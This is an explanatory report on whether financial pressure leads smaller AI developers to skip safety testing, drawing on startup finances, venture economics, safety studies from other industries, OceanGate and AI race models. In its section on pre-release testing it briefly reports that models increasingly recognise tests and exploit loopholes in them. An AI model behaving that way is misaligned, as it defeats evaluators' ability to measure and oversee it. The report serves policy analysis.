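# Cash-strapped AI startups and the incentive to cut safety corners

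## Smaller AI developers, their money and the safety work expected of them

A few laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. A much larger number of smaller developers train AI models, or substantially adapt existing ones, with far less money and computing power. Anthropic's yearly revenue, projected from recent sales, had reportedly passed $65 billion by September 2026 (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, 2026). Character.AI, a chatbot company with about 12 million monthly users, took in $5.3 million in August 2026 (Rijo, *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, 2026). At that rate, its yearly revenue would be roughly a thousandth of Anthropic's.

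Many smaller AI developers lose money every month and depend on investors to stay in business. One worry is that they will cut back on safety work, meaning testing for dangerous abilities, training against harmful behaviour, monitoring use, securing the model and responding to incidents. This worry assumes that a shortage of money leads to business choices such as releasing early, hiring few specialists or selling whatever customers will pay for soonest, and that those choices reduce safety work. For catastrophic harm, it also assumes that the model is capable enough to do a great deal of damage. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true. For example, a company short of money might release in a hurry and still test properly, or it might skip every test on a model too weak to cause large-scale harm.

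Evidence that money shapes AI developers' business choices is easy to find. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that the smaller Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have less computing power and concentrate on a single flagship model, while Alibaba has the resources to offer a whole range. In *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened*, Landymore (2026) reported that when Character.AI needed to save money, it showed its users more advertisements, tightened their usage limits and gave them cheaper models.

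It is harder to show that those choices lead to less safety work. In October 2025, while it was losing money, Character.AI also began shutting users under 18 out of open-ended chats, which presumably lost it some of its audience. The company was under pressure from families who were suing it and regulators who wanted age checks, but this was still an expensive precaution that it could not easily afford.

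If a model can help someone cause a catastrophe, anyone who wants that help needs only one developer willing to supply it, however careful the others are. If that developer has published the model for download, nobody can recall it.

### Four kinds of company

"Smaller developer" covers businesses that differ a good deal in what they build and how they pay for it.

Some smaller developers train their own large models from scratch. Arcee AI, a San Francisco company that Mark McQuade founded in 2023, adapted existing models before deciding to build its own. It had $30 million in the bank at the time and spent 65 to 70 per cent of its capital on building them, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). If "capital" means the $30 million, that is about $20 million, which matches what Arcee says its entire 2025 line-up cost, including salaries and data. VentureBeat,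 which counted 30 staff and just under $50 million raised in total, attributed the same $20 million to a single 33-day training run. The two accounts conflict, and the company's is probably more reliable because it is itemised. In September 2026 Arcee raised more money, at least $150 million according to one source, at a valuation above $1 billion.

A second group of developers starts from open weights. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine its output, and a developer that releases them openly lets anyone download, run and modify the model. Adapting such a model costs far less than training one, and both hobbyists and large firms do it routinely. TrustList's *Trajectory raises $45M Series A for a self-serve post-training platform* describes a startup that investors valued at $300 million and whose customers use its platform to train models on data from their own products.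 The best-documented example of a company adapting open-weight models is Character.AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), its chief executive told the bankruptcy court that it had cut costs by adapting these models instead of developing its own.

Character.AI's finances show how expensive it is to run consumer chatbots. The company raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, as Koebler noted in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Between January and August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and $19.7 million on staff. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, despite having roughly halved its monthly computing bill in two years. At the end of September it had 86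 full-time employees. Disney, which was negotiating to license some of its technology, hired 66 of them. Of the 18 still on the payroll, six worked on safety, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*.

Some new laboratories have a great deal of money and nothing yet to sell. Discovery Loop, which the former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean started with other senior Google people, had hired 43 staff and raised $1.2 billion by early December 2026, according to a Financial Times report that appears in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. This was a seed round, a company's first sizeable investment, which usually comes before it has any revenue. The sum amounts to about $28 million per employee, whereas Arcee had raised less than $2 million per employee before its September round.

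### Runway and burn rate

A company's burn rate is the amount by which its monthly spending exceeds its monthly income. Its runway is the number of months until its cash runs out, which is its cash divided by its burn rate.

Character.AI had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Taking the middle of that range:

runway = $59.4 million ÷ $8.5 million per month ≈ 7 months

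(This uses the operating loss as a stand-in for the burn rate. The two are close but not identical, since a loss can include costs that the company has not paid in cash, and can leave out one-off payments such as legal settlements.)

The company went to court with seven months of cash left because, according to its chief executive, lawsuits and regulators had scared off investors and no new money was coming. For a company that depends on investment, its chances of raising more money matter at least as much as the cash it has.

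The same figures put Character.AI's wage bill at just under $29,000 per person per month across 86 people, so six safety staff would cost very roughly $170,000 a month. Dismissing all six would have lengthened the runway by four or five days. The company probably had more safety staff before the Disney departures, so the true saving might have been a few times larger, but still small. Postponing a release by a month, by contrast, uses up a month's burn, $8.5 million, with nothing new to sell. If a lack of money does limit safety work at a company like this, the pressure probably comes more from delay and lost sales than from salaries.

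Being small is different from being short of cash, though people often confuse the two. Discovery Loop is small but rich, while Character.AI was small and running out of money in its last months. OpenAI is enormous, yet Landymore reported in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026) that it was struggling in December 2026 to close a $20 billion funding round after a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, a rate at which Discovery Loop's entire $1.2 billion would last about eight days.

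Being small and being short of cash should lead to different safety failures. A small company may have nobody who knows how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, even if it has plenty of money. A company short of cash may employ such a person but be unable to wait for the results. Arcee is a useful case because it was small and short of cash in 2025, and small but financially comfortable after September 2026. If lack of money limited its safety work, that work should have grown since then. If it has not, something else is the cause, perhaps the company's size or its management's priorities.

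### From training to release

A developer starts with pretraining, which means collecting text and other data and training a network to predict it. This stage takes most of the computing power in a project like Arcee's. The safety work here is removing hazardous material from the data and guarding the weights against theft. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it and has not been trained to decline any requests.

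In post-training, the next stage, the developer first shows the model examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most training against harmful behaviour happens at this stage, including training the model to refuse certain requests.

Arcee AI has published its model at several stages of training, which makes their order unusually easy to see. Its *Trinity-Large-Preview* page lists a checkpoint from partway through pretraining, after 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the finished base model, after 17 trillion. It also lists a "lightly post-trained" chat version, on which reinforcement learning was still under way, and a later version for longer reasoning. The early checkpoint was trained without examples of good answers, according to Interconnects'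 *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*. Researchers value this because it lets them see what pretraining alone produces, but anyone who builds a product on that checkpoint has to do all the training against harmful behaviour themselves.

Before releasing a model, the developer tests whether it can help with weapons or break into computer systems, and whether prompting can get around its refusals. The results can add to the developer's costs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also found that reliable testing had become harder, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A brief round of testing therefore shows less than it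 once did, which is a problem for a company that can afford nothing longer.

Two documents are relevant to the decision to release a model. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports how the developer tested it and what the tests found. A reader who has both can compare what the developer promised with what it reports having done.

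A developer that runs a released model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. Developers that publish open weights give up nearly all of this control. Customers run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see them, and copies stay in circulation even if the developer later finds a problem. Smaller developers still have reasons to publish their weights. Openness wins them credibility among researchers, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe competitive pressure to be open now that models with permissive licences have done so well.

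A company that adapts an open-weight model starts partway through this sequence. It inherits the original developer's choices about data and refusals, and its own training can unintentionally weaken those refusals. It needs to test the model again to know how its version behaves.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a related problem. The new model learns what the chosen outputs show, so if a company collects only answers on mathematics and programming, its model may gain some of the stronger model's skill in those subjects but none of its refusals.

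### What counts as cutting a corner

Skipping a test, omitting a safeguard, or releasing a model with a known fault would count as cutting a safety corner. The fair standard for judging this is what the model's abilities call for, together with anything the developer has promised in its own framework. A company that sells a small model for sorting invoices has not cut a corner by leaving out a biological weapons test, because the model could not help anyone make such a weapon. Arcee's preview is a borderline case. Arcee released the model in the middle of its reinforcement learning, which sounds hasty, but labelled it as lightly post-trained. The label does not show which tests came before the release.

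Outsiders mostly have to judge companies' safety work from what they publish. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, mostly without any legal duty to do so. More than a dozen organisations release powerful open models in China alone, so many capable developers evidently published no framework that year. Some of them may have done no testing. Others may have tested but not published the results, because writing them up takes staff time, competitors could learn from them, or a written record of a known fault would help anyone who later sues. A missing system card therefore does not prove that a developer did no testing, though it is a reason to ask questions, and a customer or regulator may consider it a serious failing in itself. Even when a company does publish a card, its tests may have been poor.

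Founders' statements in interviews are even weaker evidence. Those who spoke to Dotan and colleagues in September 2026, during a public alarm about AI risk, were thinking mostly about cybersecurity, and some were pleased at how well the new models found security flaws in their own software. That is a sensible use of the models, but it doesn't show whether a company tests the AI it sells. Better evidence comes from former employees, court filings like Character.AI's, and outsiders who test the released model. If the model's weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can run such tests.

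## How a short runway and investors' demands favour speed over safety

Investors rarely give a startup all the money it will need at once. They provide it in rounds, each of which depends on what the company has shown since the last. A seed round might pay for a prototype, the next for a product with some paying customers, and later ones for growth. This staged funding limits investors' losses, because they can stop paying when a company stalls. It also makes the runway a deadline for the founders, who need something impressive to show before the cash runs out, with enough time left to negotiate.

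A hypothetical company with ten months of cash that needs four months to raise more must have results to show investors by the end of month six. If it finishes training a model at the end of month five, it can release the model immediately and go to investors with a month of user figures. If it first spends three months testing, it releases the model at the end of month eight and has two months left for fundraising that normally takes four. As at Character.AI, the delay matters far more than the testers' pay. A company can save some of this time by testing during training or talking to investors before the release, but some tests require the finished model and many investors will want to see users.

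The money usually comes from venture funds, which invest in many young companies. Most of those companies return little or nothing, so a fund depends on a few large successes. O'Reilly (2024), in *AI Has an Uber Problem*, wrote that investors who put billions into the largest AI models expect a hundredfold return. This is a technology publisher's opinion and isn't based on a survey, but some arithmetic shows why a fund might think this way.

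Suppose a fund has $100 million and puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Each company can follow a steady plan, with an 80 per cent chance of tripling the money, or a risky plan, with a 5 per cent chance of multiplying it by a hundred. Either plan returns nothing if it fails.

- Steady plan: 0.8 × $15 million = $12 million per company on average
- Risky plan: 0.05 × $500 million = $25 million per company on average

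If all 20 companies follow the risky plan and each succeeds or fails independently, there is a 36 per cent chance that all of them fail. The fund can still expect $500 million on average, against $240 million from the steady plans. A founder has only one company, and the risky plan gives her a 95 per cent chance of getting nothing. She may well prefer the steady plan but find that no fund will finance it.

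Investors' preference for big wins favours skipping a safety test only if the time saved makes a win more likely, for instance by putting the company ahead of a rival. Skipping the test doesn't make the prize any larger. O'Reilly gives the example of ride-hailing, where Sidecar was the first company to match passengers and drivers by GPS. It fell behind when it could not raise enough money, while Uber and Lyft used their investors' billions to sell rides below cost. A three-month delay is significant in a market like that.

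O'Reilly also argues that the rush of capital has already led to bad behaviour in AI. His example is OpenAI's reported use of copyrighted material from pirate sites as training data, but OpenAI was not short of funding. Investors' demands are a separate pressure from a shortage of cash, and a rich company can still face them.

### Risk-shifting

*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, gives a different explanation for why a company near insolvency might take bad risks. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Once the company is nearly worthless, they have little left to lose, and they keep the gains from a gamble while others bear much of the loss, which is called risk-shifting.

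Suppose a company has $20 million in the bank and owes lenders $20 million. If it closes today, the lenders get everything and the owners get nothing. The owners could instead spend the money on a project with a 20 per cent chance of returning $60 million and an 80 per cent chance of returning nothing. On average the project returns $12 million, a loss of $8 million. The owners still have reason to want it, because if it succeeds they repay the lenders and keep $40 million, which makes the gamble worth 0.2 × $40 million = $8 million to them. The expected value of the lenders' claim falls from $20 million to $4 million.

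Young AI companies tend to run on investment more than on loans, so venture investors often play the lenders' role in this example. They usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before founders and employees receive anything. If a company has raised $50 million on those terms and could sell itself for only $40 million, the founders' ordinary shares would be worth nothing in a sale, so the founders have the same reason to keep gambling as the owners above. People outside the company may also bear part of the loss if its model harms them and it cannot compensate them.

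Other motives may outweigh the incentive for risk-shifting if the people in charge care about more than their stake in this one company. Most founders hope to work again. They can often raise money for another attempt after a company simply runs out of it, but probably not after their model has helped somebody carry out an attack. Some also started their companies because they were worried about AI.

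### What three months of testing costs the owners

A shortage of cash can discourage testing even when the owners have no taste for gambling. Imagine a smaller developer with a finished model and little money. If it gets its next round of funding, its shares will be worth $400 million. If it doesn't, they will be worth nothing. An incident, meaning some serious harm that people trace to the model, also makes them worthless. The value of the shares today is then:

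value = $400 million × chance of funding × (1 − chance of an incident)

Suppose a startup that ships now has a 50 per cent chance of getting funding and a 10 per cent chance of an incident. Three months of testing would cut the chance of an incident to 2 per cent, but because the startup has little cash left, the delay would also cut its chance of funding to 30 per cent.

| Choice | Chance of funding | Chance of an incident | Value of the shares |
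|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now | 50% | 10% | $180m |
| Test first, with little cash | 30% | 2% | $117.6m |
| Test first, with ample cash | 50% | 2% | $196m |

Owners who are short of cash would lose $62.4 million by testing, so they ship without testing. With ample cash, the delay would not hurt their chance of funding, and testing would gain them $16 million. The owners are equally selfish and the model is equally dangerous in both cases, so the difference in their choice comes from whether they have enough cash to wait.

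The $400 million multiplies every line of the table, so a bigger prize would not by itself make shipping early more attractive. The choice depends mostly on how much the delay reduces the chance of funding. Testing would be better for the owners if that chance stayed above about 46 per cent, so they can accept a fall of four percentage points but not one of twenty. The danger of the untested model matters much less. At the given funding chances, shipping remains better for the owners until the risk of an incident passes 41 per cent.

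The example also assumes that a company that fails to raise money is worth nothing, but some failed startups find a buyer. If the owners could sell this one for more than about $264 million after a failed round, they would do better to test, because they would have something to protect whether or not the round succeeded. The example assumes, too, that the owners lose only their shares in an incident. Testing would become the better choice if each incident also cost them a further $780 million.

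Other assumptions in the example may overstate how much testing benefits the owners. An incident hurts them only if it happens, and people connect it with the model, while they still hold their shares. O'Reilly points out that founders and employees can sometimes sell part of their holdings well before a stock-market listing. But the example also leaves out any credit the company might earn with investors or customers for testing. If large customers insisted on test results, testing might raise the chance of funding, and the owners would then choose to test without being persuaded.

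All the numbers here are invented. Anyone applying this argument to a real company would most need to measure the fall from 50 to 30 per cent, because a company with two years of cash might lose nothing from a three-month delay.

### What happens when firms elsewhere run short

Economists have tested the link between money and safety in industries with much better data than AI. Airlines are the classic case because crashes are hard to hide. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) uses accident and financial data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Its main measure is the operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of sales. It compares each year's accidents with the previous year's margin so that the cost of a crash cannot distort the result. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, or one standard deviation (a typical difference between observations),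 was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

That first estimate is imprecise and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Bad managers might both lose money and neglect maintenance, so Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years. The estimated relationship was larger and more precise in this comparison, which is strong evidence against permanently bad management as the explanation.

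Smaller airlines seem to account for most of the effect. Among them, the same difference in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20 per cent fewer accidents, while the largest carriers showed no clear relationship. Accidents are so rare that Rose could not rule out an equal effect across airlines of all sizes. She also studied incidents, which are hazards that airlines report even when no serious accident happens and are far more common, at 26 carriers between 1981 and 1986. Here the effect clearly differed by size. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small carriers and slightly more incidents at large ones.

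Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, leaving small ones freer to vary what they spend on safety. If that is right, the effect could be stronger in AI, where most smaller developers face no inspector. But her "small" carriers were sizeable, established businesses. Most AI startups lose money, many on purpose while they grow, so a negative margin is a poor guide to which ones are desperate.

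Some evidence from airlines points the other way. Brigham Young University reported on a later study by its researcher Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The study found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident became 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which performance departed from the airline's profit goal, in either direction, so the risk was highest near the goal. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously decides to cut safety to hit a financial goal, but the pattern would make sense if managers economise hardest when small savings might be enough to reach it.

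Under staged funding, a startup that has almost reached the milestone for its next round has the most to lose from a delay, while one that has no chance of raising money, whatever it does, loses nothing by testing. This contradicts the simple claim that less money means less safety.

Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines mishandled more bags and ran late more often when they were in financial distress. Bankruptcy affected quality differently, even though a bankrupt airline is presumably worse off than a distressed one. One possible reason is that a US bankruptcy court can hold creditors off while a company reorganises, which removes some of the urgency. If so, the greater risk from an AI developer would come in the months before it files for bankruptcy. The comparison is limited, however, because late flights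 are a poor proxy for dangerous ones, and because people outside an AI company don't notice a missing test the way passengers notice a missing suitcase.

#### Injuries at work

The largest of these studies, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), matched US government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies, covering 25,380 workplaces. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (again one standard deviation), injuries the following year rose by 5.6 per cent of the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for a day rose by 6.5 per cent. Both increases are larger than earlier estimates of the effect of a safety inspection that ends in a fine. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries were causing the debt.

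A company can have a lot of debt without being short of cash, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that suddenly changed companies' cash for reasons unconnected with safety. In 2004 the US government let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35. In late 2007 credit markets froze, which hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due. Swings in the oil price changed how much oil producers could spend on their other businesses. Across the three, a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces at 19 companies, but an alternative explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three unrelated settings.

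In research on financial pressure and safety, the explanation of why safety suffers is probably the part that applies best to AI. Spending on safety pays off slowly, in accidents that don't happen, and serious accidents are so rare that a manager can't easily show investors what the money bought. Companies generally don't even track what they spend on it. A company short of money may therefore cut safety spending that would more than pay for itself in the long run. Testing a model for dangerous abilities has much the same problem, because if the tests find nothing, the company has spent weeks on a result that brings in no customers.

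Workers know something about the dangers of their jobs and can ask for higher pay or leave. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with more injuries were worth less, by 6.1 per cent for each standard deviation. Factory owners thus pay for some of the harm they cause. The victims of an AI-assisted attack, however, would mostly be strangers to the developer and could not demand higher wages from it in return for the risk.

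#### Recalled products

A product recall is a closer parallel, because it concerns a fault found after the product has gone on sale. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that US companies with more debt, or a higher risk of failure, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. Companies with more debt falling due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls.

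An early draft of *Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2013) covers 816 recalls of food, drugs, medical devices, cars and consumer goods between 2006 and 2010. Moving from a company with very little debt to one with a great deal raised the chance of a recall in a given year by 1.28 percentage points, against an average of 6.73 per cent, though the published figures may differ. Company size mattered far more, since firms that sell more have more to recall. Companies with a larger market share also had more recalls, which counts somewhat against the idea that small, hard-pressed competitors are the careless ones.

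The effect of debt also seems to depend on how much pressure lenders can apply. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, which compares China with the United States, found that indebted firms had fewer product failures where the law enforces debts weakly. Debt may sometimes even improve safety by forcing managers to run the company efficiently. Cohn and Wardlaw discuss an older study in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, though its sample was small and violations are not the same as injuries.

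#### Cash in the bank

Runway depends on cash in hand, and the evidence that more cash improves safety is weaker than the headline results suggest. Rose added working capital, a measure of how easily an airline could meet its short-term bills, to her analysis of incidents. Small airlines with more of it reported more incidents, the opposite of what the theory predicts, and she could not readily explain why. Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies holding more cash had fewer injuries, but the relationship disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. The evidence that cash matters comes mainly from the three sudden shocks they studied.

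In these studies, a typical difference in finances changed the rate of accidents or injuries by between 5 and 20 per cent. If the same held in AI, a shortage of money would make a careful developer slightly less careful, not reckless. But the studies covered only established companies, most of which had regulators and a long history of accidents to learn from. An AI startup with seven months of cash is in a more extreme financial position than nearly any of them, and nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing in proportion.

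### OceanGate

In some ways, OceanGate, a small company in Washington state, is more like an AI startup than any airline is. It sold trips to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible with an experimental carbon-fibre hull. The hull imploded on June 18, 2023, killing all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. According to The Washington Times (2025), the US Coast Guard blamed design flaws, weak oversight and a workplace culture that put the company's finances ahead of safety in its August 2025 report. The Coast Guard also described OceanGate's constant need for capital and Rush's personal loans.

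Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* reprints part of the Coast Guard's report, which found that "severe financial instability, high employee turnover, and a lack of professionally qualified staff" had critically undermined the company's ability to operate safely. heise online's *Deadly Titanic dive* quotes a former employee who told investigators that OceanGate was under great economic stress and was "making decisions that compromised safety". The Daily Beast's *Damning Titan Sub Report Reveals Bullying That Led to Implosion* reports that another said the company had asked staff to go without pay for a time and promised to make it up later.

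OceanGate stored the Titan submersible outdoors to save money, and the Coast Guard's report found that the company's financial pressures in 2023 had increased the risk to the hull, according to Jalopnik's *Everything OceanGate Did To Doom Titan Submersible Outlined In 335-Page Coast Guard*. This case links a specific saving to a specific danger, which the statistical studies cannot do.

Lack of money was only one of the causes, and it may not have been the main one. The NTSB (2025), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, carried out its own inquiry and listed four safety issues: poor engineering, a flawed analysis of the sensor data from the hull, a failure to tell rescue services about the expedition, and inadequate rules for such vessels. The sensor analysis is the most interesting of these for AI, because OceanGate had paid for a system to monitor the hull and then misread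 its data. More money would have helped only if the company had spent it on people who could interpret the data, and if Rush had listened to them. The Coast Guard found that he had ignored safety warnings.

Rush seems to have believed that the Titan was safe enough, since an owner who is shifting risk onto others does not usually board the submersible with them, and Rush died aboard it. A shortage of money probably made that belief more convenient. Something similar could happen in an AI company whose founders sincerely think that their model is harmless and have no spare months to check.

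OceanGate is a single case, and people study it because it ended in disaster. Many companies run short of money without causing any deaths. The case is evidence that financial trouble can contribute to a fatal decision, but not of how often it does.

### Investors who wait, and investors who leave

Some investors do fund AI research with no product in sight. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. They said that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that its business model would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Within three months it had raised $1 billion. It has no release date to meet, so the calculation in the testing example doesn't apply to it, at least while its money lasts.

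Safe Superintelligence also suits the way venture funds make money. A company that might build a superintelligence is about as large a prize as an investor could imagine, and a fund that can afford to lose most of its bets can afford to wait for one of them. The appetite for enormous wins that pushes some startups to hurry can therefore pay for patience in others. Whether a startup gets that patience may depend on how much investors trust its founders before they have produced anything. Sutskever could raise $1 billion on his reputation, but Arcee AI could not have asked for the same terms when it began building its own models.

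Other investors may encourage caution because they stand to lose from an incident. Character.AI's failure to raise money after the lawsuits is the clearest example. Founders who saw this have a financial reason to avoid harming their users. An incident at one company may also damage others. In the 2013 draft by Kini and colleagues, competitors' share prices fell slightly when a company announced a recall, perhaps because investors expected tighter rules for the whole industry. A venture fund that owns stakes in ten AI companies would then have reason to restrain the most careless one.

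According to the same draft, however, a recall cost the company's own shareholders an average of 1.72 per cent over the eleven trading days around the announcement, whereas an incident in the testing example wipes out the shares completely. Large public companies can survive a scandal that would bankrupt a startup, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But if a startup could survive an AI incident, its owners would have even less reason to pay for tests.

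Research on other industries suggests that financiers' effect on safety depends on which of them are paying attention and what they want. When a company breaks a condition of its loans, its lenders gain a say in how it spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that the resulting pressure to cut costs made workplaces more dangerous for ordinary employees. Zhang (2025) found that injuries were also more common when shareholders were distracted, especially in badly governed firms, which suggests that attentive shareholders may help. Lenders mostly want their money back soon, whereas shareholders own part of whatever the company becomes. Venture investors are shareholders, often with seats on the board, so they are well placed to insist on testing. It is less clear that they do, since they also decide when to stop funding the company.

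Very little of what AI investors ask about safety becomes public, because pitch meetings and most of the contracts that follow are private. The reporting by Dotan and colleagues in September 2026 covers founders, not their investors, but it shows which kind of safety has commercial appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell cyber-defence on a large scale when both needed fast revenue growth before listing their shares. Defending customers' computers is safety work that brings in money, so investors don't have to be patient, whereas testing whether a company's own model could help someone make a weapon brings in none unless customers or regulators ask for the results.

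Investors backed away from Character.AI after the alleged harm became public. When a company skips a test, they have no comparable event to react to. In the testing example, nine out of ten companies that ship immediately never have an incident, and they look better run than the companies that waited to an investor who asks only about growth.

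## How falling behind rivals affects safety choices

The company in the testing example has no rivals, so a delay hurts it only because its investors won't wait. Most developers also have competitors, and whichever releases first may take the customers, the publicity or the next round of investment. Researchers have modelled this kind of race since at least 2013. Their models mostly describe companies trying to build the world's most powerful AI, which few smaller developers attempt. But the worry that a struggling developer will cut corners rests partly on the same reasoning, and the models support it less than one might expect.

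### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum of μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

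A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, represents how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses:

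s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Suppose each team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, capability and safety choices carry equal weight in deciding the winner, and no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. Two teams then each choose a safety level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent.

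A team that knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals' instead chooses a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. This is the closest the model comes to the worry about smaller developers. However, weaker teams never cut safety enough to overtake a stronger one, so the most capable team always wins.

If there are two teams, e is 1 and μ is 2, a team's safety level is half its capability, and so is its chance of winning:

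| Team's capability | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster if it wins | Chance that it wins and causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1.9 | 95% | 5% | 4.75% |

The weakest team is reckless but rarely gets to build anything. A middling team is the most likely to cause a disaster. But the overall risk is lower with a middling team in the race than with a very weak one (37.5 per cent against about 50), because the rivals that the middling team beats would have been even less careful.

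When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, divided by e. The leader drops its precautions when a rival is close behind, but a rival far behind has no effect on it. A startup that nearly catches a leading laboratory could therefore make the race more dangerous by leading the laboratory to drop its precautions, whatever the startup's own safety standards.

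In this model, only the winner's AI can do harm. That may be reasonable for an AI that takes control of the world, but it is wrong for one that helps somebody make a weapon. A careless developer in tenth place could still cause harm by supplying such an AI, if the AI were capable enough. The model also leaves out budgets. Safety slows the teams down but costs them no money, and none of them can go bankrupt.

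### Dividing money between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival.

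Researchers found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe once a firm reaches AGI. In an invented example, three firms share $12 billion and each spends half of its $4 billion on speed and half on safety. The industry spends $6 billion on speed, and the winner has spent $2 billion on safety. If six firms share the same $12 billion and each spends two-thirds of its $2 billion on speed, the industry spends $8 billion on speed and the winner has spent only about $0.7 billion on safety. Some of that fall in safety spending occurs because each firm has less money. Even if the six firms had kept to an even split, the winner would have spent only $1 billion on safety.

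With enough firms in the market, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she works, that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In a made-up example, a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and a rival already racing has a 60 per cent chance of causing one. If the firm joins, it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 80, provided there is no catastrophe.

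- Stay out: −0.6 × 100 = −60
- Join, if the risk stays at 60 per cent: −60 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 80) = −44

The firm joins the race, although both firms would be better off if neither raced. It would still join if its entry raised the risk to as much as 71 per cent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the related argument that a disaster which hits every competitor equally cancels out of each one's decision about whether to move first.

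This reasoning is much weaker for a firm with little chance of winning. A firm with a 2 per cent chance, instead of 50, would join only if its entry raised the risk by less than about 0.6 of a percentage point, even if competing cost nothing.

#### What extra money does

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can do more safety work while also developing faster. Above a critical number of competitors, firms race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, and extra resources make a catastrophe more likely.

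A shortage of money makes the race more dangerous when there are few firms and less dangerous when there are many. The usual account, in which a company short of money cuts corners on safety, fits only a race with few firms. When there are many, an investor who rescues struggling developers could make the race more dangerous. It is hard to know which case applies to AI, because a handful of companies compete at the frontier and many more compete below it.

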